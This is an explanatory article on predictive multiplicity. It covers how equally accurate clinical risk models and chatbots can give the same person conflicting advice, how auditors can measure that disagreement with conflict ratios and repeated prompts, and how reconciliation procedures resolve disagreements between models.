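Developers of clinical models can draw a bootstrap instability plot to see how much a model's predictions depend on the particular patients in its training data. The developer starts with the finished model and the data behind it, and then:

1. draws a bootstrap sample of the same size as the original data;
2. repeats the whole development process on that sample, including any selection of predictors and tuning of settings;
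3. does this several hundred times and records each new model's prediction for every patient;
4. plots the new predictions vertically against the original model's prediction, usually with lines that enclose the middle 95%.

If the points lie close to the diagonal, another sample of patients would have led to much the same predictions. A tall column of points above and below the diagonal means that patients with that predicted risk could easily have received a very different prediction.

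The developer can also reduce each patient's column to a number. If the original model gave Ana 9%, and her ten figures came from bootstrap models, the average distance from the original would be 2.2 points. The classification instability index, the share of models that put her on the other side of the threshold from the original, would be 0.4. Unlike the conflict ratio, this index can exceed 0.5. If the original prediction were 11%, it would be 0.6, meaning that most of the bootstrap models classify her differently from the deployed model.

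A bootstrap plot covers only one way of building a model, so it doesn't show what a different type of model would have predicted. It also normally includes every bootstrap model, even those that perform worse than the original. To calculate a conflict ratio for equally good models, a developer still has to remove those whose performance falls outside the tolerance.

### Why conflict gathers near the threshold

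Ana's models conflict only because the clinic's 10% treatment threshold lies between their lowest and highest predictions. If the threshold were 5%, all ten would recommend treatment, and if it were 15%, none would. Her conflict ratio would be 0 in both cases, even though the predictions would be the same.

How much models disagree about treating a patient depends on how far their average prediction is from the treatment threshold, relative to how widely their predictions spread. If treatment starts at 10% and the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, half of the models fall on each side of the threshold when the average prediction is 10%. About 16% of them fall below it when the average is 12%, and about 2% when the average is 14%. For a patient with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of six points, the risk estimates are much less certain,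 but the models almost all agree on treatment.

The estimates themselves also tend to spread most around 50%, for a separate reason. Logistic regression and most neural networks first calculate a score and then convert it to a risk p between 0 and 1. A small change in the score moves the risk by about p(1 − p) times that change. The multiplier is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the same small change in the score moves a 50% risk nearly three times as far as a 10% risk. When the threshold is also near 50%, the two effects are easy to confuse.

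In the first experiment in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each on simulated data, where they knew every case's true risk, and tested them on 10,000 cases. With 500 training cases, all the models were 72–74% accurate on average. For cases with a true risk of 40–50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%, they measured the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of each case's predictions, which is less sensitive than the full range to a few odd models. The width was 26 percentage points for ordinary logistic regression, 39 for a network with one hidden layer and 49 for a network with two. With 5,000 training cases, it fell to 8 points for logistic regression and 13–15 for the networks.

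Each of those models was trained on a different sample. When Miller and Blume kept the 500 cases fixed and changed only the random seed, ordinary logistic regression gave identical predictions, while the interval for the two-layer network was still 13.7 points wide. For these cases, the seed's effect was little more than a quarter as large as that of resampling the data, although they describe the two effects as comparable.

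The paper also reports how often two retrained models gave different yes-or-no answers for the same case. This "decision flip rate" is 1 minus self-consistency, so its maximum is about 0.5, although the paper gives its scale as 0 to 1. Flips were concentrated near the threshold and rare elsewhere.

In the second experiment, Miller and Blume used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, to predict death within 30 days. About 7% of the patients died, and the decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' predictions again varied more than those from logistic regression, but most of the extra variation was among high-risk patients, whose estimates were so far above the threshold that the decision didn't change. That may be fine if the estimate is used only to decide whether to treat, but it is more of a problem if a doctor tells the patient the figure or uses it to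 decide whom to see first.

The models' similar accuracy in this experiment is weaker evidence of equal performance than it looks. Both kinds of model were 92–93% accurate on a fixed sample of 500 patients, but a model that predicted survival for everybody would also have been about 93% accurate. Miller and Blume also compared the models' log loss, which is better evidence because it depends on the predicted risks.

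### How much clinical models disagree

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used records of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, 19% of whom had a blood clot in a deep vein. They fitted five types of model to the same six predictors. The threshold for further investigation was only 2% because a missed clot can be fatal.

Two of the patients show how a threshold can turn similar risk estimates into conflicting advice, and very different estimates into the same advice. For the first patient, ordinary logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1%, a neural network 1.2% and ridge regression (logistic regression with a penalty on large weights) 2.8%. These estimates are within two percentage points of each other, but they led to conflicting advice. For the second patient, the estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, but every model gave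 the same advice.

The first patient's conflict is less troubling than it seems. At a threshold of 2%, ridge regression flagged all 6,087 patients, so it could not rule out a clot in anyone and a clinic would have good reason to discard it. The neural network's calibration looked good overall, but about 5% of the patients it put below 2% had a clot, so it underestimated risk where the decision is made. Both models, like ordinary logistic regression, had a C statistic of 0.84. The random forest and the fifth model, a support vector machine, had slightly lower C statistics and were visibly miscalibrated. The study demonstrates well how little a shared C statistic guarantees, but it is much weaker evidence that models a clinic would actually accept disagree this much.

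Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, studied 4,377 adults with covid-19 at five Brazilian hospitals between March and August 2020, of whom 28.4% died. They trained five popular types of model on 70% of the patients, using age, sex, vital signs and blood tests from around admission, and tested them on the other 30%. All five had C statistics of 0.85 or 0.86.

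Their risk estimates were much less alike. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in one model's estimates that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other's. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. R² is a lenient test of agreement, because two models would score a perfect 1 if one's estimates were always half the other's.

The yes-or-no predictions are easier to interpret. All five models were right about 66.5% of the test patients and wrong about 11.5%. They disagreed about the remaining 22%, so ambiguity was 0.22. That is a lot of disagreement for only five models. Models don't always disagree this much, and those in a study of Catalan prisons mostly agreed.

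Before training the covid-19 models, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho copied the records of patients who died until deaths and survivals were equally common. This pushes the models' estimates up, so they shouldn't be read as ordinary risks. A model that learned perfectly from such data would give about 50% to a patient whose real risk was 28%. They used no measure of calibration, so nobody can tell from the results how much five well-calibrated models would have disagreed.

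They also looked for groups of patients in which some models did better than others, which would give a doctor a reason to prefer one model's answer. In a group with low white-cell counts and signs of severe illness, TabPFN had a C statistic of 0.75, while the other models were near 0.85. But the five groups total 4,384 records, more than the roughly 3,064 patients in the training data and exactly the number that copying the records of patients who died would produce. The researchers appear to have split the records into training and test portions after copying, so copies of the same patient could have ended up in both. A model that memorises patients well would then look better than it is. The difference between the models may be real, but confirming it would require repeating the comparison without the copies.

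### What agreement is worth

In the covid-19 study, all five models made the same prediction for 78% of the test patients, and that prediction was wrong for about one in seven of them. Because self-consistency and the conflict ratio don't use the patient's outcome, a hospital can calculate them before the outcome is known, but they can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

Agreement is still useful evidence that a prediction is reliable. Cooper and colleagues split the Adult data into cases with a self-consistency below 0.75 and the rest. A majority vote of the random forests was wrong on about 8% of the more consistent cases and close to 40% of the less consistent ones. So in that dataset, disagreement identified people for whom prediction was little better than guessing. An auditor should run the same check on past data with known outcomes before assuming that a low conflict ratio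 means a reliable prediction.

### When only a few models are available

Training 100 models takes little compute for a logistic regression but may be infeasible for a large neural network. With only a few models, simple counting misses a lot of conflict. If Ana's clinic had picked three of her ten models at random, there would have been a 20% chance that all three gave the same advice, making her conflict ratio appear to be 0. For Chloe, about whom only one model dissents, the chance would have been 70%.

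The clinic can recover some of the lost information by looking at the predicted risks as well as the advice. Three models that give Ana 7%, 9% and 9% agree that she shouldn't be treated, but their average is only 1.7 points below the threshold, so it wouldn't be surprising if a fourth model disagreed. The distance between the average and the threshold is the ensemble's margin.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the margin with a second quantity. They make many small random changes to the numbers that represent a case and record how much each model's prediction moves. A prediction that jumps when the input barely changes is likely to differ in another good model too. Their score is:

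score = |average prediction − ½| − average change in prediction under small changes to the input

A high score means the models' average prediction is far from an even chance and each model is stable around this case. There is a proof that, under some assumptions about how smooth and how similar the models are, a case with a high score in the full set will probably also have a high score in a small ensemble. The probability rises as the developer adds models and random changes. The proof's bound on this probability is conservative, so a developer can't use it to work out how many models are needed in practice.

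Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT with different random seeds to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and kept 100 versions whose error was within three percentage points of the lowest. They then drew small ensembles from the 100 and sent low-scoring cases to a human reviewer. About 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Ensembles of three to ten models gave most of the improvement, but larger ensembles also sent more correct answers for review.

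The score also tracked disagreement among the full 100 models better than either the margin or the sensitivity to small changes alone. Here the largest gain came from going from one model to five. If a developer can train only a handful of models, five to ten seems a sensible target, but the evidence comes from tests on text and on tables of income and bank-customer data, not on patients. The models also differed only by random seed, so the tests may have missed conflict that resampling the training data would have revealed.

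A clinic would need to replace the ½ in the formula with its own treatment threshold. Ana's average of 9.6% is more than 40 points from ½, so the margin would make her look like one of the clinic's safest cases, but her average is only 0.4 points from the clinic's threshold of 10%. The change is easy, and the mathematical argument doesn't seem to depend on the particular threshold, but Banerjee and colleagues tested only ½. The clinic would also have to choose a new cut-off for the score, because even a margin of three or four points may be large when treatment starts at 10%.

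## Testing a language model for conflicting advice

Anyone can ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor or how to invest their savings, whereas hospitals and banks decide whose details go into a risk model. A single chatbot can also give the same person conflicting advice, without a second model. Suppose Omar, a 45-year-old who has had a fever and a cough for three days, asks a chatbot whether he needs a doctor. It might tell him to wait, then tell him to see a doctor today when he asks again.

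### Where the conflicting answers come from

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes its answer word by word. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can lead to a different recommendation. Sampling variation is the difference between a model's answers to the same prompt.

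The answer can also depend on how the user words the question, or on the instructions the company adds to it. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where prompt formats score equally well overall but produce different answers to the same question. As Ganesh (2025) points out in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, many developers now write prompts for an existing model instead of training their own, so their choice of prompt can be as arbitrary as the choice of a random seed.

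Finally, the answer Omar gets depends on which model he asks. He may have picked the chatbot because it was already on his phone, and the company that runs it may replace the model without his noticing.

### Why similar benchmark scores aren't enough

Two chatbots with similar scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) may not be equally good at answering Omar. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored five models on 270 real questions about digital security. The three commercial models had similar average scores for quality, with 8.67 out of 10 for GPT 5.5, 8.52 for Gemini 3.1 and 8.47 for Claude 4.7. But GPT 5.5 did best on only five of the nine topics. Gemini did best on three, including scams and other social engineering, and Claude did best on application and data security. With 30 questions per topic, some of these leads may be luck,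 but a similar average doesn't guarantee similar quality on the topic a user cares about.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that how researchers present a case to a health chatbot affects how often it appears to fail at triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care).

Even a model that scores well on the right task may do worse on other cases. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system in which a language model answers the questions in telephone nurses' guidelines and a fixed rule then picks the level of care. The system was 95% accurate on 566 scenarios written to test those guidelines. It was 41% and 58% accurate on two outside sets of cases, though clinical experts thought those cases contained too little detail.

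A deployer therefore has to compare models on cases like those its users bring. If two chatbots give Omar conflicting answers, his advice depends on which one he uses, but without that comparison the deployer can't tell whether the two are equally good or one is worse at triage.

### How to run the test

An auditor can separate the three sources by changing one thing at a time:

1. Fix the facts about the user, and start a new conversation for every run so that nothing carries over from the last one.
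2. Run the identical prompt at least 20 times.
3. Change only wording that shouldn't affect the advice, and run each new version as many times as the original.
4. Do the same with each of the other models.
5. Code every answer as one of a few recommendations chosen in advance, and calculate the conflict ratio for each prompt and model, with an interval around it.

The auditor should also record the model version, the settings, the date and whether the chatbot could search the web. The auditor should test the product people use, since the model may answer differently through a developer's direct connection than in the public app.

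Rewording a medical question can accidentally change its meaning; "I can't shake this fever" may suggest a longer illness than "I have a fever". For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a physician who had not seen any of the chatbots' answers checked whether each of the 60 rewritten cases kept the facts and urgency of the original and sounded like a patient. Ganesh argues that audits should use paraphrases that users are likely to write, because a failure on a prompt that nobody would type may not be a realistic risk.

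Coding the recommendation takes similar care, because a single word can change the advice and answers with very different wording can all tell Omar to wait. Many answers also contain a fallback, such as "rest at home, but go to hospital if you become breathless". The triage researchers told their coders to ignore such contingency advice and score the main recommendation, which here is "wait". They used two language models as coders and reported each model's results separately. A physician also labelled 24 of the answers without seeing either model's label. An auditor would probably want to check more than 24. If a chatbot always told Omar to see a doctor but the coder misread one answer in 20, the auditor would report a conflict ratio of 0.05 that came entirely from coding errors.

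### How much 20 runs can tell

Suppose the auditor runs Omar's question 20 times, and 6 answers say "wait" while 14 say "see a doctor today". The conflict ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. Another 20 runs would probably give a somewhat different split, so the auditor also needs an interval for the share of "wait" answers that the chatbot would give in the long run. The Wilson interval works reasonably well with so few runs:

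(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so the chatbot might tell as few as one person in seven to wait, or as many as about half. Above 50%, "wait" would be the majority answer, so the conflict ratio itself can't be above 0.5. With 100 runs and the same split, the interval would narrow to about 22–40%.

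Unanimous answers are also weaker evidence than they look. If Omar got "see a doctor" in all 20 runs, the interval for "wait" would still reach 16%, or 28% if there were only ten runs.

An auditor can easily mistake sampling variation for an effect of wording. Suppose a model answers "wait" 30% of the time to each of two versions of Omar's question, so the wording has no effect. If the auditor runs each version once, the recommendations will still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

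The remedy is to compare agreement between wordings with agreement within each wording. If the second version instead produced "wait" 60% of the time, two runs of the same version would agree 55% of the time on average, but a run of one version would agree with a run of the other only 46% of the time. This nine-point gap is the square of the difference between the two versions' shares of "wait" answers, (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and would be zero if the wording had no effect. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether the way an auditor accesses a model changes its health answers. It runs each question three times per access mode and measures how much the contents of the answers overlap within each mode and between modes.

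An auditor who pools runs from several wordings shouldn't count each run as separate evidence about the effect of wording. If the wording completely determined the answer, the auditor would learn no more from 100 runs spread over five wordings than from five runs, one per wording.

### Repeating the same prompt

Repeating a prompt changed financial advice only slightly in an audit published in October 2026. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models what percentage of a client's financial assets should be in stocks. The clients were 800 real households from a US survey, and the prompt gave each one's age, education, income, wealth and willingness to take risks. For 200 of the households, the researchers ran the prompt twice. The recommended share changed between runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the steadiest model, Gemini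 3.8 Flash, and 4.2 points for the least steady, Mistral Large 4. Because these are averages, the recommendations for a few households could have changed much more, and two runs are too few to show which households get unsteady advice.

The advice changed far more when the client's answer to the risk question changed. The survey had asked the same people this question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of them chose a different one of the four answers in 2009. Bakshi and colleagues swapped one year's answer for the other's and kept every other fact the same. The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among the households whose answer had changed.

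This larger movement occurred because the model received a different fact, so it is neither sampling variation nor prompt multiplicity. Some clients' attitudes had surely changed too, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But people also answer such questions inconsistently for no good reason. In a second sample, people rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between, and the change in rating moved the advice by 11 to 18 points. An auditor who had only repeated prompts would have called this advice stable, so it is worth also testing other answers the user might plausibly have given. In a scripted test, when the client corrected the first answer in response to one clarifying question, the average movement fell from 33.5 points to 1.9.

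Researchers testing free-text advice have to decide what counts as a change. Kim and colleagues ran each of their 270 security questions ten times on each model. They picked out the sentences that addressed the question and used another language model to estimate whether the sentences from one run implied those from another. A model's answers to a question counted as consistent if the average score over all 45 pairs of runs was above 0.5. By this measure, the models answered between 89.6% (Qwen 3) and 97.4% (Llama 4) of the questions consistently.

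That threshold is lenient. If every agreeing pair scored 1 and every conflicting pair scored 0, a question with seven answers recommending one thing and three recommending the opposite would average 0.53, because 24 of the 45 pairs would agree. It would count as consistently answered, and so would Omar's question, with its 14–6 split. Real scores can fall between 0 and 1, and they also drop when one answer is merely more specific than another, so the percentages aren't a good estimate of how many users would get contradictory advice. Contradictory answers do occur, though. Two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS makes a website safe both scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, but one stated that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the site's domain, and the other that it guarantees only encryption.

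Stable overall performance can hide these changes, just as it can with risk models. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 records twice to find those that belonged in a review. It found 261 of the 316 eligible records in the first run and 262 in the second, but 29 eligible records were found in only one run. The runs disagreed on 94 records in all. More than 94 records must have had results that could change between runs, because even a record sorted by coin flip would get the same result twice half the time. If the two runs were independent, there were probably about 188 or more such records.

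A deployer can also make a model more or less stable by changing the system around it. Janiszewski and colleagues tested four triage methods, all using GPT-5.2, by running each one ten times on the same 50 scenarios. Each answer was one of five levels of urgency.

| Method | Average accuracy | Answer changed between runs | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers guideline questions, fixed rule decides | 96.6% | 3 of 50 | 47 | 0 |
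| Model reads the guideline and decides | 91.8% | 6 of 50 | 43 | 1 |
| Model alone | 65.8% | 10 of 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Model with web search | 70.6% | 13 of 50 | 28 | 9 |

The flip rate, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one change in ten runs, was 6% for the first method and 26% for web search. This rate rises with the number of runs, so an auditor can't compare it directly with one from a study that used three or 20 runs. The first method had an advantage because the researchers tested it on scenarios built around its own guidelines. Still, it seems plausible that a fixed rule leaves less room for chance than a web search, which may find different pages each time.

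### Changing the wording or the format

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 language models for prompt multiplicity on eight sets of factual questions. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across the orders. But for 61% of the questions, the answer it chose depended on the order. Llama3-8B-Instruct was just as accurate but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions.

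These percentages shouldn't be applied to today's chatbots. The models were released between 2021 and 2024 and did so badly on Med-HALT that many of their answers may have been guesses. Chatbot users also rarely give the model a list of options to rank.

The same experiments suggest why letting a model look things up can create new conflicts. When models retrieved Wikipedia passages, they made fewer factual errors overall, but they began giving varying answers to some questions that they had always gotten wrong in the same way. Different paraphrases of a question often retrieved different documents, especially for questions whose answers varied.

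There is less evidence about how wording affects realistic advice. Bakshi and colleagues reworded their financial prompt in three ways for 100 households. One version told the model to act in the client's best interest, another had the client speak in the first person, and the third asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. When a client's risk answer changed, the advice moved about as much on average as it had under the original wording, with a difference of between −1.4 and +2.5 points. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words. However, the researchers only compared a client's two risk answers within each wording, so they didn't test whether each client got the same advice under every wording. They have released all 77,014 replies, so somebody could use them to test this.

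### Changing the model

If Omar asks several chatbots, their answers could vary so much that the advice he gets depends on luck, or be so similar that a second opinion is worthless. Researchers call the second possibility monoculture. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested for both in 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between these extremes. The models were more alike than wild variation would imply, but they rarely all turned down the same person. A single model's answers also varied somewhat when the prompt changed. The tasks had a fixed set of answers, so they are closer to a lender's decision than to an open-ended conversation about a cough.

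Similar models can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Whether that is too much agreement depends on how much an analyst would expect from independent models. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each is still 80% accurate, but they would agree on 76% of the questions even if neither had influenced the other. An analyst who ignored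 the difficulty of the questions would mistakenly report eight points of excess agreement.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The study reanalysed two large collections of test results, one covering 72 language models and the other 451. With a baseline that ignored question difficulty, the models seemed to agree far more than independent models would. When the baseline allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

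But this doesn't prove that the models are independent. Analysts have to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, the excess reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They advise justifying the choice of models, questions and baseline in advance, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

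Omar's conflict ratio doesn't need such a baseline because it only describes how the answers split. The baseline matters if an auditor wants to treat agreement among ten chatbots as ten separate opinions. In the larger collection, the models fell into clusters that seemed to reflect who developed them rather than what they were good at, so ten related models should probably get less weight than ten unrelated ones.

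### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

GPT-5.2 on its own gave the same answer in all ten runs for 40 of the 50 triage scenarios, but for 12 of those 40 that answer was wrong. An auditor who checked only for consistency would have passed all 40. Most of GPT-5.2's mistakes on these scenarios sent patients to more urgent care than they needed, which is usually less dangerous than the reverse but would still fill emergency departments. In the security audit, the most consistent model, Llama 4, had the lowest average quality and gave good answers to only 47% of the questions.

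An auditor who knows the correct answers should therefore report accuracy and agreement separately. Suppose one chatbot is always right about six patients and always gives the same wrong answer about four others, while a second is right in six of ten runs for every patient. Both are 60% accurate on average. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, uses two other measures that would distinguish them. One is the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt, which is 60% for the first chatbot and zero for the second. The other is the share of cases in which a system gives the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong, which is 100% for the first and zero for the second.

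Automatic methods for detecting false answers can miss such persistent mistakes too, because many of them rely on signs of uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues tried four of these methods on three sets of questions. The methods' scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. They say these methods detect consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong, given the six successes, but an answer that passes such a detector can still be false.

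### Removing the variation without removing the doubt

Developers can train a model to vary its answers less. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) describes a way to do this, tested on a small version of Llama 3 with job and investment recommendations. The method gives the model several versions of the same question, such as one from "a boy" and one from "a girl", and rewards it when the answers are similarly informative. The trained model varied less than the original. This training makes sense when a company uses a model to explain its warranty or leave policy, because a correct answer exists and everyone should get it.

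Advice to Omar is different, because the split between "wait" and "see a doctor today" may reflect real doubt about which is right. Training could turn a 14–6 split into 20 identical answers without teaching the model anything new about fevers. Omar would at least get the same advice as other people with his symptoms, but asking again would no longer show him or an auditor that the model's answers had been split. Prabhune and colleagues' reward doesn't prevent this, because they chose settings where the correct answer is ambiguous and so didn't make the reward depend on correctness. The reward also compares how much information the answers contain, and "wait" can be as informative as "see a doctor today".

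Lowering the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely next word, can hide doubt in the same way. In the financial audit, it also didn't help with the larger problem, since the advice changed just as much when the risk answer changed.

A model can also become more consistent by giving less weight to what the user says. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that people's answers to the risk question are unreliable, some gave more consistent advice, but they relied more on the client's age and moved cautious clients towards a standard mix of investments. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. An auditor of a model that has become more consistent should ask for repeated runs from before the change, and test the model on cases with known answers to check whether it also became more accurate.

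## Checking whether evidence can settle the disagreement

Ana's ten models put her ten-year heart risk between 6% and 14%. Waiting to see whether she has a heart attack wouldn't tell her clinic which model is right. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* repeats a warning that no outcome can disprove a predicted risk unless the prediction was 0% or 100%. That is true for one patient, but for a group of patients the clinic can compare the predictions with the number who fell ill, which sometimes shows that one of two conflicting models is wrong.

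### Whose risk the figure describes

A person's predicted risk depends on which other people count as similar. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how likely a man called Sam is to die within 12 months. An insurer could use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. Matching on alcohol and exercise as well would give a different group and probably a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Matching on everything the insurer knows about Sam doesn't solve it, because the group would shrink until it contained only Sam. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but that a forecast can still be useful if the forecaster says what information it is based on.

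Doctors can compare a patient with many different groups to estimate risk. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* cites a review that found 363 models for predicting cardiovascular disease. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes an earlier comparison of two models that predict death in intensive care. They performed about equally well on 11,320 patients, and their average predictions were only one percentage point apart. But for 19.8% of the patients, the two predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they had only three in common.

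Both figures can be correct. Suppose a model that uses only age gives 1,000 people a risk of 10%, and a model that also uses blood pressure gives 500 of them 4% and the other 500 16%. If 20 people in the 4% group and 80 in the 16% group fall ill, both models are perfectly calibrated. If the clinic knows Ana's blood pressure, it still has a good reason to use the second model.

Models can also differ because they predict different things. *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice* compared several heart-risk models on the same people. A group whose risk averaged 10% on the Framingham score averaged 3.9% on another model, partly because Framingham includes more kinds of event. Evidence can't settle that part of the difference, because the clinic has to decide which events it cares about.

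### How reconciliation works

Overall performance scores are a poor way to choose between models that predict the same thing from the same information. *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* found that standard measures didn't always rank the true model first, even when it was one of the candidates. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, look only at the people about whom two models disagree. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs two tolerances: ε, the gap between predictions that counts as a disagreement, and α, the share of people that counts as many. It then works as follows:

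1. Find everyone for whom the predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom model A predicts the higher risk and those for whom model B does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. Pick the group and model with the largest value of (group's share of the population) × (gap between prediction and outcome)².
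5. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in the group by the size of the gap, and go back to step 1.

The procedure works because the two models can't both be right about such a group. If A's predictions are all more than ε above B's, their averages are also more than ε apart, so the observed rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model lowers its mean squared error (the Brier score) by exactly the quantity in step 4. As long as the models disagree about at least α of the population, one of the two groups contains at least α/2, so the best available correction lowers the error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. Reconcile rounds its corrections slightly, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16 per round. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and it ends only when the models differ by more than ε for less than α of the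 population.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has records of 2,000 people with known outcomes, and neither model's developers used those records. The clinic sets ε at five points and α at 5%. For 200 of the people, A predicts a 30% risk and B predicts 10%. Twenty-four of them, or 12%, had a heart attack.

A's predictions are 18 points too high and B's are two points too low, so Reconcile lowers A's by 18 points. This cuts A's mean squared error within the group by 0.18² = 0.0324. The group is a tenth of the population, so A's error over the whole population falls by 0.00324. A now predicts 12% and B predicts 10%. The gap is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

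The data are strong evidence against A's prediction. If A had been right, about 60 of the 200 people would have had heart attacks, and chance would rarely have moved that number by more than 13. B predicted 20, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and the actual 24. However, the data don't show whether 10% or 12% is closer to the truth.

If the models had disagreed about only 20 people, the same gap would have been much weaker evidence. A would have predicted six heart attacks among them. Two heart attacks would roughly match a 12% rate, but even if A were right, there would be two or fewer about 4% of the time and three or fewer about 11% of the time. With α at 5%, Reconcile would not change A, because 20 people are 1% of the population.

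The records have to be new to both models. If one model had memorised them, the procedure might "correct" the better one.

### Whether equally good models can really disagree

Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially unless somebody can improve at least one of them. By accuracy they mean squared error. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity that gives a simple way to see why:

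error of the averaged model = average of the two errors − (mean squared disagreement)/4

If two models have the same squared error and differ by 20 points for a tenth of the population, their mean squared disagreement is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Averaging them must then reduce the error by 0.001, and nobody needs any outcome data to know this. (Outcomes can still help a lot. In the clinic's example, averaging A and B would give 20%, which is eight points too high.)

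The mathematical claim is correct, but predictive multiplicity can still occur. Developers usually choose the best model of a particular kind, such as a small decision tree, and the average of two small trees usually isn't a small tree. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that models can still disagree under such restrictions. To apply a correction to a new patient, the clinic must run both original models to see whether the patient belongs to the group it applies to. If the clinic chose a short formula so that doctors could check it by hand, reconciliation would defeat that purpose.

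The guarantee can also require millions of records. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). To guarantee agreement within five points for 90% of people, that expression equals 3.2 million, and the factors it leaves out make the real number larger. This is far more than most hospitals have, though Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. The formula covers the worst case, and real models may need much less data.

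Models that agree "almost everywhere" can still give conflicting advice to two groups of patients. The first is the share α for whom the models may still differ by any amount. Roth and colleagues imagine one such patient, Kasey, and can tell him only that few people are in his position, so an organisation can give his case extra attention. The second group is patients whose predictions differ by less than ε. With a tolerance of five points, Reconcile would do nothing about the gap between Ana's predictions of 9% and 11%, although her clinic would treat her on one and not on the other.

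Different starting models can also reconcile to different answers. Stern has an example of six patients, three of whom have the event, and nine equally good ways of dividing them into a high-risk and a low-risk half. Let each patient stand for thousands of identical people, so that data aren't a problem. Types P, Q and R always have the event, and X, Y and Z never do. Three models predict 67% for their high-risk types and 33% for the rest:

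- Model 1 puts P, Q and X in the high-risk half.
- Model 2 puts P, R and Y there.
- Model 3 puts Q, R and Y there.

Models 1, 2 and 3 are all perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. Reconciling models 1 and 2 with a tolerance of ten points gives P a risk of 67%, while reconciling models 1 and 3 gives 50%. The true rate for P is 100%. Reconciling models 1 and 2 never corrects the 67%, because their predictions for P never disagreed.

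Somebody who noticed the two results could reconcile them, and P would then get 100%. The answer a person gets therefore depends on which models someone has thought to compare. Roth and colleagues offer a way to test one model against many rivals using a single set of records, but someone still has to come up with the rivals. They also say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth.

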